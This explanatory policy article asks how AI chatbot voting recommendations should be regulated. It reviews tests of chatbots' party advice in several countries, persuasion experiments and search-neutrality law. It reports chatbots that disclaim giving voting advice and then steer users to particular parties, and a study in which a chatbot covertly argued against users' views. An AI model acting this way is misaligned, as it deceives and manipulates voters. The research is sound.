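# Should AI recommendations be regulated like search ranking, editorial speech or professional advice?

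## What an AI recommendation is and why its legal category matters

An AI recommendation is an answer in which a chatbot singles out one or a few options as the ones the user should choose. Chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok, are conversational AI services that answer questions in their own words, with or without searching the web. The provider is the company that trains or runs the chatbot and decides how it behaves. People ask chatbots which running shoes to buy, which medical treatment to accept, where to put their savings and which party to vote for.

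Legal systems have long had rules for people and companies that influence others' choices, such as doctors, financial advisers, newspapers, broadcasters, search engines and campaigners, but the rules differ greatly. A newspaper may endorse a candidate for any reason its editors like, while a financial adviser who recommended funds that way could lose her licence. Most lawmakers have not yet decided which of these rules, if any, apply to chatbot providers.

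A voter in an election with many parties tells a chatbot that she wants a lower consumption tax, more public spending on childcare and tighter immigration, and asks which party to vote for. The chatbot names one party and gives reasons. A man of fifty asks which fund to put his pension savings in, and a patient with early prostate cancer asks whether to have surgery or radiotherapy.

### What separates a recommendation from other answers

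The chatbot could have answered the voter without recommending anything. It could have stated a fact, such as that Party A's manifesto promises to cut the consumption tax by two points. Anyone can check that against the manifesto, and the voter still decides how much it matters. The chatbot could also have returned a ranking, which orders other people's content or offers for the user to choose from, such as ten links to party websites. The order matters because people click on what comes first, but the alternatives remain on the screen. A recommendation leaves them out or mentions them only in passing.

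An advertisement can look exactly like a recommendation, but somebody with an interest in the choice has paid for it. Erikson (2026), in *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let’s Regulate Accordingly*, noted that OpenAI was testing advertisements in ChatGPT and warned that chatbots could work sponsored political content into their answers.

A persuader starts from a conclusion and looks for arguments that will move the listener towards it, while an honest recommendation starts from what the listener said she wants. Chatbots can persuade effectively. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) reports that arguments packed with information convinced people most, and that the most persuasive arguments tended to be the least accurate. But the voter cannot tell persuasion from recommendation by reading the text, because a paragraph of reasons for Party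 A reads the same whether the provider set the system up to find her best match or to promote Party A.

Some answers are on the border between information and recommendation. In the New York Times report that The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *Who should I vote for?*, a Georgia voter, Chris Johnson, asked ChatGPT before his state's 2026 primary which candidate was the most libertarian. He worded this as a question of classification, but he was choosing a candidate, and after some resistance ChatGPT gave him one name. Mia Taylor, in Los Angeles, photographed her ballot and asked Claude whom to vote for, and Claude declined. When she then asked for links to progressive groups and for strategic options, Claude advised a vote for the incumbent mayor, Karen Bass. A legal definition of recommendation that required the words "you should vote for" would not cover the answer Johnson got.

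A recommendation also contains judgments that are not in any source document. Before Japan's lower-house election of February 2026, the governing Liberal Democratic Party raised the possibility of a zero consumption tax on food for two years. Takahashi Masamitsu of the news agency Jiji Press put the cost at about five trillion yen a year and thought the money would be hard to find, in an article for *ボーターズ* (2026), the magazine of 明るい選挙推進協会, a Japanese foundation that promotes fair elections. If the voter had asked her question then, the AI would have had to judge whether a temporary cut on food counts as the lower tax she wants, whether the party would deliver it, and how to weigh tax relief against immigration control.

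Voting advice applications, such as StemWijzer and Kieskompas in the Netherlands, use a published method to compare a user's answers to a fixed questionnaire with the parties' positions. Two people who give the same answers get the same result and can find out why they got it.

### How a chatbot arrives at an answer

The provider first trains a language model (a program that predicts how a text continues) by adjusting it until its predictions fit an enormous body of text well, much of it from the web. The model learns a great deal about large, old political parties, little about small ones, and nothing about events after the provider stopped collecting text. For example, Japanese politicians founded the Centrist Reform Coalition in January 2026 for a vote on 8 February, so a model trained only on text collected before January would have learned nothing about the party.

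The provider then trains the model further to shape its behaviour, such as declining to name a candidate or presenting several sides. People or other AI systems compare sample answers, and the training makes the preferred kind more likely. Anthropic says it trains Claude to treat political viewpoints "with equal depth, engagement, and analytical rigor", The Philadelphia Inquirer reported.

Besides training a model, the provider gives it instructions before the conversation starts, for instance on how to handle elections. Users do not normally see these instructions. A company that builds its own service on someone else's model can add its own. Retraining a model takes time and money, but a provider can rewrite an instruction in an afternoon and change its chatbot's answers that evening.

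When asked about a current election, many chatbots also search the web. Software fetches pages and adds them to the text the model works from. Miyazaki and Hall (2026), in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, gave several chatbots profiles of invented Japanese voters and concluded that this fetching may shape the advice as much as training does. Campaign strategists have noticed this and now publish more material in formats that chatbots handle well, such as bullet points. According to XYZ's *When chatbots become political advisers*, firms already sell services that raise a client's visibility in chatbot answers.

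The last input is the user's own text, which includes her three wishes, anything she said earlier in the conversation and, in some services, notes saved from previous ones. David Rand, who studies AI persuasion at Cornell University, warns that chatbots tend to mirror the user's views. *Voters using AI to choose candidates in Japan’s upcoming general election* (Komine and Hamada, 2026) reports that a company employee in Tokyo suspected the same and started asking for advice "from the viewpoint of a neutral third party".

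The model produces its answer piece by piece, usually choosing each piece with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. It can also invent details to fill gaps. When a reporter for the newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun asked Gemini which candidates in a Tokyo constituency were keen on help for families with children, two of the four names it gave did not belong to real candidates. A bad answer to the voter may come from an old news article, a training choice, an instruction, a cleverly formatted party website or her own phrasing. The provider fully controls the training and the instructions but has much less control over what parties publish or what she types.

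### How many people ask

Few people so far use chatbots to decide how to vote. Many more use them to follow politics, and survey questions often don't separate the two. AlgoSoc's *1 in 10 Dutch citizens are likely to ask AI* (2025) reports a survey of 1,220 people that a consortium of universities ran before the parliamentary election of October 2025. One in ten said they were likely to ask an AI tool for advice on candidates, parties or election issues, and 77% said they were unlikely to. Among those aged 18 to 34, 17% said they were likely to. The question measures intention, and it also covers people who only want a policy explained.

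British surveys better separate seeking political information from deciding how to vote. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports that 9% of 2,499 adults surveyed just after the July 2024 general election said they had used chatbots as a source of political information. By spring 2026 the share had reached 20.3% in a survey by Sayeh Yousefi, Ben Tappin and Jens Koed Madsen, which LSE announced in *How AI is shaping elections* (2026) and XYZ summarised. Their article, republished on Spill, reports that only 4.5% had used AI to help decide whom to vote for, though 14.1% were open to it. More than three quarters saw AI-generated political information as neutral, which matters for any rule that relies on users to be wary.

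Other British polls had similar results. Lepper's *Almost one in three voters saw 'deepfake' AI content of candidates* (2026) reports a poll for the think tank Demos in which one in five people had used an AI service to learn about the May 2026 elections. The poll surveyed 2,005 adults, according to Opinium's *AI, elections and online misinformation*. In the Scottish Parliament election that month, 7% of respondents and 13% of those aged 16 to 24 used chatbots to help choose how to vote, according to the University of Strathclyde's *More than one in 10 voters under 25 used AI*.

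Van Green's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026), a Pew Research Center survey, found that 8% of U.S. adults were using chatbots for information on the November midterm elections. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) adds that 40% of that group sought suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for. That is about 3% of all adults, or some eight million people, with a wide margin because the group included only 427 respondents. In May, 15% of voters had said they planned to seek political information from chatbots, according to caucusai's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, so fewer people may have used chatbots this way than planned to. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), 63% of adults were uncomfortable with using a chatbot to help pick a candidate.

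The evidence for Japan is thinner. Komine and Hamada counted 4,700 posts on the social network X in January 2026 that asked Grok election questions. Many asked about candidates' records or requested a fact-check, but the count doesn't show what share of the electorate asks Grok such questions. The evidence on trust is firmer. In *生成ＡＩ利用者の利用実態に関するアンケート結果* (2026), a survey by Japan's Consumer Commission (消費者委員会), more than half of the 1,442 users of generative AI said they trust generative AI.

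Far more people consult chatbots as patients than as voters. In June, the Pew Research Center (2026) found that a quarter of Americans say they use chatbots to diagnose symptoms.

### Who owes what to whom

Each body of law that might govern these answers assumes a different relationship between the provider and everyone else. Search law treats the provider as a gateway to content and offers made by others. Press law treats it as a speaker, like a newspaper that endorses a candidate. Broadcasting law developed around the few companies to which the state had assigned a scarce public frequency. Professional law treats the provider as a trusted adviser whose client cannot easily judge the advice. Deception law treats it as a trader making claims to customers, and election law treats it as a participant in the contest, alongside parties and campaigners.

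The choice among them decides what the provider must do and who can take it to court or to a regulator. In broad outline:

| If the provider counts as | it owes | to | and a case can come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| a gateway | consistent ordering, without favour to its own services | the sites and firms in the results | regulators, and rivals who lose custom |
| a speaker | no balance, only respect for limits such as defamation law | the people it speaks about | people it defames, and the provider itself against a government that interferes |
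| holder of a scarce channel | coverage of public controversies, with a hearing for opposing sides | the audience as a whole | the broadcasting regulator, often after a complaint |
| a trusted adviser | competent advice, free of undisclosed conflicts of interest | the individual client | the client, and the licensing body |
| a trader | claims that do not mislead | consumers | consumer agencies, and in some countries consumers or competitors |
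| a participant in an election | compliance with campaign rules | voters and rival candidates | election authorities, prosecutors and often rival candidates |

Suppose the chatbot names Party A, although Party B fits the voter's wishes better, because Party B's website blocked the search software. If the law treats the provider as a gateway, Party B has the grievance. If it treats the provider as an adviser, the voter has the grievance, but she will struggle to sue. The pension saver can show a financial loss and the patient an injury, but a misdirected vote has no monetary value, and the voter would have to give up the secrecy of her ballot to prove that she cast one. If the law treats the provider as a speaker, neither she nor Party B has a claim, and a government that ordered the chatbot to mention Party B could be sued.

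Private lawsuits therefore work much better for the saver and the patient than for the voter, and rules on voting advice will probably need a public authority to enforce them. Brazil took this approach in March 2026, when its Superior Electoral Tribunal banned chatbot voting advice outright.

### The free-expression guarantees

Regulation under any of these labels must be consistent with the constitutional protection of speech, and arguments about that depend on whether a rule is content-based and whether it discriminates by viewpoint. A content-based rule applies to speech because of its subject or message, whereas a limit on loudspeaker volume applies whatever the speaker says. Viewpoint discrimination is a narrower and more serious category, in which the government treats speech better or worse because of the opinion it expresses. A ban on all chatbot voting recommendations is content-based,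 since an official must read the answer to know whether the ban covers it, and a ban on recommending opposition parties would also be viewpoint discrimination.

The First Amendment to the US constitution forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech, or of the press". It binds the government, not private companies, so a provider that tilts its chatbot towards one political party does not violate it. American courts usually uphold a law that regulates speech based on its content only if the government shows that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Most such laws fail this test, and those that discriminate by viewpoint almost never survive. Commercial advertising gets weaker protection and fraud gets none, which is one reason it matters whether an AI's answer counts as an opinion or a sales claim.

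Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty among 46 states, protects the freedom to hold opinions and to "receive and impart information and ideas". It expressly lets states license broadcasters. It also permits other restrictions if they are set out in law, serve a listed aim, such as protecting the rights of others, and are "necessary in a democratic society". The European Court of Human Rights therefore weighs a restriction against its purpose, whereas an American court would start from a strong presumption against it. Article 11 of the EU's own Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the same freedoms against EU legislation.

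Article 21 of Japan's constitution guarantees speech, press "and all other forms of expression" and prohibits censorship. It lists no exceptions, but Japanese courts read it together with the constitution's references to the public welfare and have allowed considerable limits on campaigning. The Supreme Court has repeatedly upheld a ban on door-to-door canvassing that would be unlikely to survive in the United States.

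A chatbot is not a person and has no free speech rights, but its provider may have them as a speaker and its user as a listener. Lawyers use the term "listeners' rights" for the audience's interest in receiving information, whoever or whatever produced it. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights explicitly includes that interest, and the US Supreme Court has read it into the First Amendment. So a ban on AI voting recommendations restricts voters as well as providers, even if no human wrote the answers.

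## What chatbots do when asked how to vote

Between October 2025 and November 2026, researchers and regulators in several countries asked chatbots thousands of times which party a voter with given views should choose, then compared the answers with some standard of a good match. The chatbots usually named or clearly favoured one party, and in most of the tests they favoured a few parties much more often than the voters' views justified.

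### Japan's election of February 2026

Miyazaki and Hall ran the largest test. In the last week before Japan's lower-house election on 8 February 2026, they sent 36,300 requests to five AI models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, all with web search on. Each request described a man or a woman from a city or the countryside in one of eleven regions. Nearly all also gave the voter a left-leaning or right-leaning opinion on one of twelve issues and called it the voter's most important policy. The model had to choose one of eleven parties and write its name on the first line. The researchers repeated the resulting 1,100 profiles from day to day.

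The voter's stated opinion affected the recommendation far more than any other detail about the voter. Changing the voter from a man to a woman moved the Liberal Democratic Party's share of recommendations by at most seven percentage points. A voter who wanted to keep Article 9, the pacifist clause of Japan's constitution, was 37 to 98 points more likely to be recommended the Japanese Communist Party than a voter who gave no opinion, depending on the model. A voter who wanted to amend the constitution was 50 to 68 points more likely to be recommended the Liberal Democratic Party.

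This is partly good, because an adviser should respond to a client's opinions. But on every issue where the Communists held a left-leaning position, at least one other party held the same one, most often the Social Democratic Party. A voter who mentions only Article 9 has given no reason to prefer the Communists to the Social Democrats, yet the version of Grok that searched both X and the web named the Communists in about 98% of such answers.

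The models did not generally lean left. When the voter gave no opinion, OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini and both versions of Grok named the Liberal Democrats in 41 to 50% of answers and the Communists in fewer than 2%. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to choose more than half the time.

The voter who wants a lower consumption tax, more childcare spending and tighter immigration would get a less predictable answer, which would depend largely on the wish she puts first. Asking for no consumption tax on food hardly changed the Communists' share of recommendations, and ten of the eleven parties promised some kind of cut to the tax. Childcare came up only in a statement that also opposed higher defence spending, and that statement raised the Communists' share by 58 to 87 percentage points. When the voter wanted fewer foreign workers, GPT-5 Mini declined to name a party 38% of the time, compared with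 20% across all profiles. Miyazaki and Hall gave each voter only one wish, so their results don't show how the models would respond to all three together.

The researchers attribute the Communists' advantage to what the models can read. The party keeps its whole website open, including its newspaper, *Shimbun Akahata*, while Japan's big news publishers block the software that AI companies use to collect pages. The party's site was among the three most-cited sites for GPT-5 Mini and both versions of Grok. Party websites, mainly the Communists', were the leading type of source in 42% of GPT-5 Mini's answers. In a separate exercise, models sorting thirty web addresses into journalism and public relations often put party pages under journalism. *Akahata* has a masthead and signed editorials, so that label is not plainly wrong, but a voter who reads "according to news reports" would not guess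 that a party wrote them.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the pattern. After the election the researchers repeated the test without web search, and left-leaning opinions still moved all four models towards the Communists. The effect was much weaker for Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini, but not for GPT-4o Mini or Grok. In March 2026 they also tested stronger models. For GPT-5.4, a left-leaning opinion added 56 points to the Communists' share with web search and 60 without it. For Claude Opus 4.6 the figures were 43 and 42. Live search cannot be the main cause in these two models. The party's open pages may instead have been in the models' training text, or the models may associate left-wing views in Japan with the country's best-known left-wing party.

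Competing companies' chatbots ended up with the same tilt, so probably none of the companies planned it. A law against deliberate steering, in which a provider shapes answers towards an aim other than the user's, would not address this problem.

### How a voting advice application computes a match

Researchers need a standard to judge whether a recommendation is wrong, and many take one from voting advice applications. Users of these applications respond to a short list of policy statements, about 30 in StemWijzer and Kieskompas and 38 in Germany's Wahl-O-Mat. The software then ranks the parties by how closely their answers match the user's.

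Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, give a common version of the calculation, which political scientists call a salience-weighted proximity model:

Cⱼ = − Σᵢ wᵢ · |xᵢ − zᵢⱼ|

Here xᵢ is the voter's position on issue i, zᵢⱼ is party j's position on the same scale, and wᵢ is the issue's salience, or how important the voter says it is. The vertical bars give the size of the gap between voter and party, regardless of direction. The formula multiplies each gap by the issue's importance, adds up the results and puts a minus sign in front. A party that agrees with the voter on everything scores zero, and the others score below zero.

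The following example uses invented numbers. Positions run from 1 to 11, where 11 means strongly in favour, and importance runs from 1 to 5.

| Issue | Importance | Voter | Party A | Party B | Weighted gap, A | Weighted gap, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the consumption tax | 5 | 9 | 11 | 3 | 5 × 2 = 10 | 5 × 6 = 30 |
| Spend more on childcare | 3 | 10 | 4 | 9 | 3 × 6 = 18 | 3 × 1 = 3 |
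| Tighten immigration | 2 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 2 × 5 = 10 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Total | 10 | | | | 38 | 39 |

Party A scores −38 and Party B −39. Voting tools often show percentages instead. The worst possible score here is −100, which is a ten-point gap on every issue multiplied by the total importance of 10. That makes Party A a 62% match for the voter and Party B a 61% match.

Party A offers her the tax cut and little else, while Party B is close to her on childcare but far from her on tax. If she had rated the tax cut 4 instead of 5, their order would have reversed, with Party B leading by 63% to 60%.

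Suppose, again hypothetically, that 10,000 voters hold these views. A voting advice application shows all of them both parties, one point apart, and they can decide on other grounds, such as the party leaders or the likely coalition. A chatbot that names only the best match recommends Party A to all 10,000. Some users of the application will also look only at the top party, but the runner-up and its score are on the screen, while the chatbot's users may never learn there was one.

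In Japan, the models did not pick at random between parties that were nearly tied for a voter. Voters who mentioned only Article 9 were exactly tied between the Communists and the Social Democrats, but Grok gave nearly all of them the same answer. Random picks would at least have divided these voters between the two parties, and random mistakes largely cancel out across an electorate. Mistakes that all favour one party add up.

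### The Netherlands, Hungary and Denmark

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found a similar concentration before the parliamentary election of 29 October 2025. According to Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien's *Fact check*, it gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's Le Chat 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament and compared their advice with the results from StemWijzer and Kieskompas. The authority's *AP warns* (2025) reports that either Geert Wilders's Freedom Party or the alliance of GreenLeft and Labour ranked first in over 56% of cases. For one chatbot the figure was above 80%.

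Parliament had 15 parties at the time (Reuters, *Dutch watchdog warns voters against using AI chatbots ahead of election*, 2025). If each party had the same number of profiles, an adviser that matched every profile to its own party would have named those two parties about 13% of the time. The chatbots almost never suggested the Christian Democrats or the Farmer-Citizen Movement, even when a profile matched their views.

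Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, said that one party on the left and one on the right "sucked up all the votes" in their part of the spectrum. He thinks language models pick a safe option on the correct side and struggle to tell similar parties apart. The results only partly fit his account, because the chatbots also recommended JA21, a young right-wing party with little press coverage, surprisingly often. Van der Burgt wants chatbots to decline voting questions, as they decline requests for help with improvised weapons. Some researchers think chatbots that give voting advice could count as high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act.

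The authority ran a second test before the municipal elections of March 2026 and warned that chatbots ignore local parties, according to NL Times' *voting aid* page. Models know little about small parties in general, and many local parties exist in only one town. During the same campaign, people used AI to generate voting aids for particular towns. The Dutch Ministry of the Interior's *Beantwoording Kamervragen Bikker (ChristenUnie) over het bericht dat AI-gegenereerde stemhulpen kiezers misleiden* (2026) summarises press reports from Gouda, Leiden and De Ronde Venen that some of these tools listed parties that did not exist or asked about matters outside the council's powers. The maker of keus.nl, the best known of these tools, took it offline. The ministry added that it had no means of banning or regulating such tools.

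The starkest example comes from a small test of the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini in March 2026, three weeks before Hungary's election. The test was run by the Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties), a Berlin-based group. In Liberties' *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026), the researchers copied each party's official positions from the Hungarian voting tool Voksmonitor and pasted them into a chat as sets of views. They asked whom to vote for, repeating each request ten times, and also asked for percentage matches. The full design came to 200 answers, and the preliminary report covers the two leading parties, the governing Fidesz and the opposition Tisza.

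Gemini picked out Fidesz in all ten answers to the Fidesz profile, but picked out Tisza in only one of ten answers to the Tisza profile. ChatGPT never put Tisza first for the Tisza profile and mentioned it in only two of ten answers. Five of the ten answers named the Democratic Coalition among the closest matches, though it was a small party with no serious chance of entering parliament, according to polls. All ten also discussed parties that were not running. When the researchers asked for percentages, ChatGPT gave scores to many parties but never to Tisza. For the same request, it put one party's match at 25–35% in one answer and 60–70% in another.

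Ten answers per profile are too few to estimate these rates precisely, but a gap of ten correct answers to one is too large to be luck. Tisza's short history as a major party may explain the gap, though JA21's good results in the Netherlands suggest that this isn't a general rule.

In the Hungarian test, the chatbots also often said they could not tell the user how to vote, then gave an analysis that pointed to particular parties. Atkinson and Saproza recall that before the 2024 US election, OpenAI said it had instructed ChatGPT to "not express political preferences or recommend candidates even when asked explicitly". They found that most of the models they tried would recommend a party if pressed. Simon argues in *What Happens When AI Gives You Voting Advice?*, written for Liberties, that the cautious opening may even make the rest of the answer more credible. A legal rule that a provider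 could satisfy with a disclaimer would therefore do little for voters.

In Denmark, a team under Stephanie Brandl built fictitious voters from real candidates' answers to a newspaper's election questionnaire. In February and March 2026, they tested which parties models from six families, including those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, recommended to these voters without any extra information about Danish politics. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers*, the models disproportionately recommended the Red–Green Alliance on the far left, the Moderates in the centre and Liberal Alliance on the right. Some models never put the Conservatives, the Liberal party Venstre or the Denmark Democrats first. When the models filled in the questionnaire themselves, their answers placed them in the centre or to the left of it. One would not expect a left-leaning model to favour Liberal Alliance,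 so a model's own answers to political questions are a poor guide to the advice it gives.

### Would German voters have been better matched?

These tests measure how often chatbots miss the right party, but voters miss it too, so an adviser that makes mistakes could still improve on what people do alone. Atkinson and Saproza tested this with 6,022 Germans who voted in the February 2025 federal election and then took part in a large academic survey. Respondents gave their positions on taxes and social spending, immigration and climate policy, and rated how important each issue was to them. The researchers gave Gemini 3 Flash these answers, in files of twenty people, and told it to choose a party for each person. They used the formula above, with party positions from a survey of political scientists, to compare Gemini's choice with the person's actual vote.

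For just over half of the respondents, the party Gemini recommended was closer to their views than the one they had voted for. For about a third it was the same party, and for roughly 12% it was further from their views. The average gain was equivalent to being about 1.5 points closer to one's party, on the eleven-point scale, on an issue of the highest importance. People with little interest in politics gained the most, 43% more than the most interested, and the least educated gained 32% more than the most educated. Voting advice applications mainly attract young, educated people who already follow politics, so a chatbot might help the voters those tools miss.

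The finding is encouraging, but the test was easy for Gemini because it received precise numbers on three issues, while a real user writes a few vague sentences. The measure also ignores every other reason for a vote, so someone who chose a party for its leader, or to keep another party out of government, is counted as having chosen badly. The plain formula would have done even better than Gemini, because by definition it finds the closest party for everyone.

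Gemini agreed with the formula for 68% of respondents. It recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of all respondents, while the formula chose the AfD for 19% and just under 15% said they had voted for it. It recommended the left-wing party Die Linke to fewer than 2%, against 5% for the formula. Most of the extra AfD recommendations went to people whom the formula matched with the Christian Democrats or the liberal FDP. Atkinson and Saproza suggest that the AfD may appear more often in the training text, or that Gemini may rate the Christian Democrats as softer on immigration than the experts do, but they cannot tell which. Germans who followed Gemini's recommendations would on average have voted for a party closer to their own views on these three issues, but the AfD would have gained votes that the formula gives to other parties on the right.

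### How far the tests can be trusted

Much depends on what researchers count as the right answer. The formula assigns each voter the nearest party on a list of issues that somebody else chose, and a different list or distance measure would change some of the matches. Measurements of the models' own leanings can also depend heavily on the test, as Barmettler (2026) shows in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*. When he gave 66 models the questionnaire from the Swiss voting tool Smartvote, they agreed most with parties on the left. He then gave nine leading models the official booklets for 48 real Swiss referendums and told them to vote, and the eight he could analyse mostly sided with the centre and centre-right. GPT-5.4 answered consistently across Switzerland's four national languages 98% of the time, but Mistral's model did so only 50% of the time. Anthropic and OpenAI run their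 own tests of political balance, and those results must also depend on the choice of questions.

Most of the tests used artificial voters who stated their views once, in neat sentences. Real users ask follow-up questions and object to answers, and the chatbot may have saved information from their earlier conversations. In Japan, the researchers also used the models through the interface for software developers, so the instructions that providers add to their public chatbots may not have applied. The Hungarian test avoided that problem by using the public websites.

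Providers have since replaced many of the models in these tests, but at least in Japan, the effect persisted in stronger models. The four that Miyazaki and Hall tried in March 2026 still raised the Communists' share by 39 to 60 points when the voter held left-leaning views and the model could search the web. The newest models may behave differently, and researchers would need another test to find out.

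Most of the evidence also comes from countries with many parties, where near ties between similar parties are common. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported just before the US midterms that chatbots were recommending candidates to Americans and getting facts about voting wrong. A race with only two serious candidates usually has no third party for the chatbot to overlook, so factual mistakes may matter more in the US than concentration.

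### Effects on voters

None of these tests observed anyone voting after taking the advice. The evidence that chatbots can change political opinions comes from other experiments, in which researchers instructed the chatbot to argue for one side.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), people in three countries talked to a chatbot that advocated one of the leading candidates. In the United States, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by around 10 points. Political advertisements usually have much smaller effects.

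In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

These were single conversations with a chatbot that openly argued for one side. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot that, without telling them, argued against their views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, their opinions had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after one openly persuasive conversation. The gap may not be due to secrecy, because most people do not often discuss economic policy with a chatbot and so may have heard far less of the hidden argument. Still, the result suggests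 that a provider would struggle to shift its users' opinions with occasional slanted remarks.

The voter's situation differs from all of these because nobody has told her chatbot to win an argument, and she has asked it for a conclusion. She may follow its advice more readily than an advocate's because she believes it starts from her own wishes. She may also have already settled on a party and want only a second opinion. *Chatbot Voting Advice Applications inform but seldom sway young unaligned voters* (Velez, Green and Sevi, 2025) provides the closest evidence, and its title summarizes the result. Young people without a party should be among the easiest to sway, so most of the electorate would probably be swayed less. However, that chatbot was built to give voting advice, and a general one that names a single party may have a different effect.

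ChatGPT never put Tisza first for voters who shared the party's positions, but Tisza defeated Fidesz in Hungary's April 2026 election and won a two-thirds majority. Simon writes that Liberties does not claim the chatbots affected the outcome. She is concerned about closer elections, where a small number of misdirected voters could decide who governs.

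## Search ranking: a duty not to favour

Website owners have long accused search engines of favouritism, and regulators have spent more than fifteen years deciding how to respond. Search neutrality is the idea that a search engine must order results by consistent criteria and not favour its own services or views. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so lawmakers might extend the idea to them.

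### Three versions of neutrality

Advocates use the term for three different duties. A ban on self-preferencing stops a company from giving its own products better placement than its rivals', so a search engine that also runs a hotel-booking service must rank that service by the criteria it applies to Booking.com. A duty of equal treatment covers all content, including content the search engine doesn't compete with, and would forbid it to push a small newspaper down the page for no good reason. Under a duty of disclosure, the company can order results as it likes but must publish its main criteria.

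Suppose the voter types her three wishes into a search engine, which puts Party B's site on the fourth page. Party B can't complain of self-preferencing, because the search engine doesn't own a party. Under a duty of equal treatment, Party B could demand a higher ranking if its site is as useful as those above it. A duty of disclosure would only help Party B find out the reasons for its ranking.

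The duties also differ in how much a regulator must know. Officials police self-preferencing by comparing how a company treats itself with how it treats others, which they can do without knowing the best order of results. Policing equal treatment requires them to decide which differences between websites justify a different place, so they need their own view of good ranking. They police disclosure by checking that the published criteria match what the software does.

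### Can a ranking be neutral?

Bracha and Pasquale (2007), in *Federal Search Commission?*, made the case for regulating how search engines manipulate and structure their results. They argued that the First Amendment permits such rules and that the rules need not expose trade secrets. They also doubted that competition would prevent manipulation, since users seldom notice what is missing from a results page. Goldman, in *Pasquale & Bracha on Regulating Search Engines*, objected that they had concentrated on companies that deliberately demote a particular site by hand. That limit matters for chatbots too, because probably nobody chose their tilt towards the Communists in Japan.

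The idea reached a wider public in December 2009, when Adam Raff, co-founder of the British price-comparison site Foundem, attacked Google in a New York Times opinion article for placing its own maps and other services first. He took the name "search neutrality" from net neutrality, the principle that internet carriers must treat all traffic alike. *Search Neutrality ≠ Net Neutrality* (2009) disputed the comparison within days.

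In *Some Skepticism About Search Neutrality* (2011), the law professor James Grimmelmann examined eight proposed meanings of neutrality and thought none workable. A search engine that treated all websites equally would be useless, he argued, because people use it to tell websites apart. A duty to return the most relevant results would be too vague to enforce, and a duty to return only "good" results would let officials decide what people may see. A fully public algorithm would mostly help spammers.

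These objections rest on the claim that search is subjective, because a search engine has to guess what each user wants. In *The Structure of Search Engine Law* (2007), Grimmelmann gave the example of someone who types "apple". She may want the computer company's website, a new laptop, some fruit or only to check that her connection works, so no single order of results suits everyone who types that word.

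Grimmelmann left abuse of market power to antitrust law and hidden advertising to the rules on stealth marketing. His argument is strong against requiring equal treatment but much weaker against banning self-preferencing, because an official can see that a search engine has exempted its own price-comparison service from a penalty without knowing which service is best.

### The Google Shopping case

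The European Commission brought almost exactly that case after Foundem and others complained. Google ran its own price-comparison service, now called Google Shopping, and showed it in a box with pictures at or near the top of the results page. Google also used algorithms to demote sites with little original content, which included most price-comparison sites, but it did not apply them to its own service. The highest-ranked rival appeared on average on the fourth page of results, while the first page received about 95% of clicks.

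The Commission argued that Google used its dominance in general search to win in a separate market, comparison shopping. Rivals needed visitors to earn money, attract shops and improve their services. After some of the demotions, their traffic from Google fell by 85% in the United Kingdom and 92% in Germany. The Commission argued that shoppers would have less choice and pay higher prices, and in June 2017 it fined Google €2.42 billion.

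Google appealed and lost, first at the EU's General Court in 2021 and finally at the Court of Justice on 10 September 2024. The Court of Justice held that a dominant company that favours its own products breaks the law only if, in the circumstances, it has departed from competition on the merits. Here the judges relied on the importance of traffic to price-comparison sites, on users' habit of clicking the top few results, and on the rivals' inability to replace the visitors they lost. They rejected Google's argument that the Commission needed to meet the strict test for companies that refuse rivals access to an indispensable facility, because Google did give its rivals access to its results, but on worse terms than it gave itself.

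Rivals can also sue for damages. The advertising trade site PPC Land reported that a Stockholm court awarded Klarna Technologies about £950 million for harm to comparison shopping. Foundem complained in 2009 and waited fifteen years for the final judgment, during which time a party that had lost votes to a biased ranking would have fought several more elections.

### The Digital Markets Act

The EU passed the Digital Markets Act in 2022 partly to avoid such long cases. The act applies to "gatekeepers", companies that the Commission designates because other businesses depend on their platforms to reach customers. Article 6(5) forbids a gatekeeper from ranking its own services more favourably than similar services from other companies.

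On 23 July 2026 the European Commission fined Google €460 million for breaking this rule (*Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). The remaining €430 million concerned Google's app store. The Commission's decision, *Case DMA.100193* (2026), lists comparison shopping, flights, trains, hotels, translation, sports results and games among the favoured services.

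The Commission applied a three-part test, described by PPC Land, which is met when Google offers a service distinct from its search engine, other companies offer similar services, and Google treats its own better. In EU law a search engine searches, in principle, all websites, so Google's solitaire game falls outside the search engine because Google wrote it. Its panel of sports scores does too, because Google fills it mostly with data licensed from selected suppliers. Better treatment can mean a higher position, more pictures or more things that a user can do without leaving the page.

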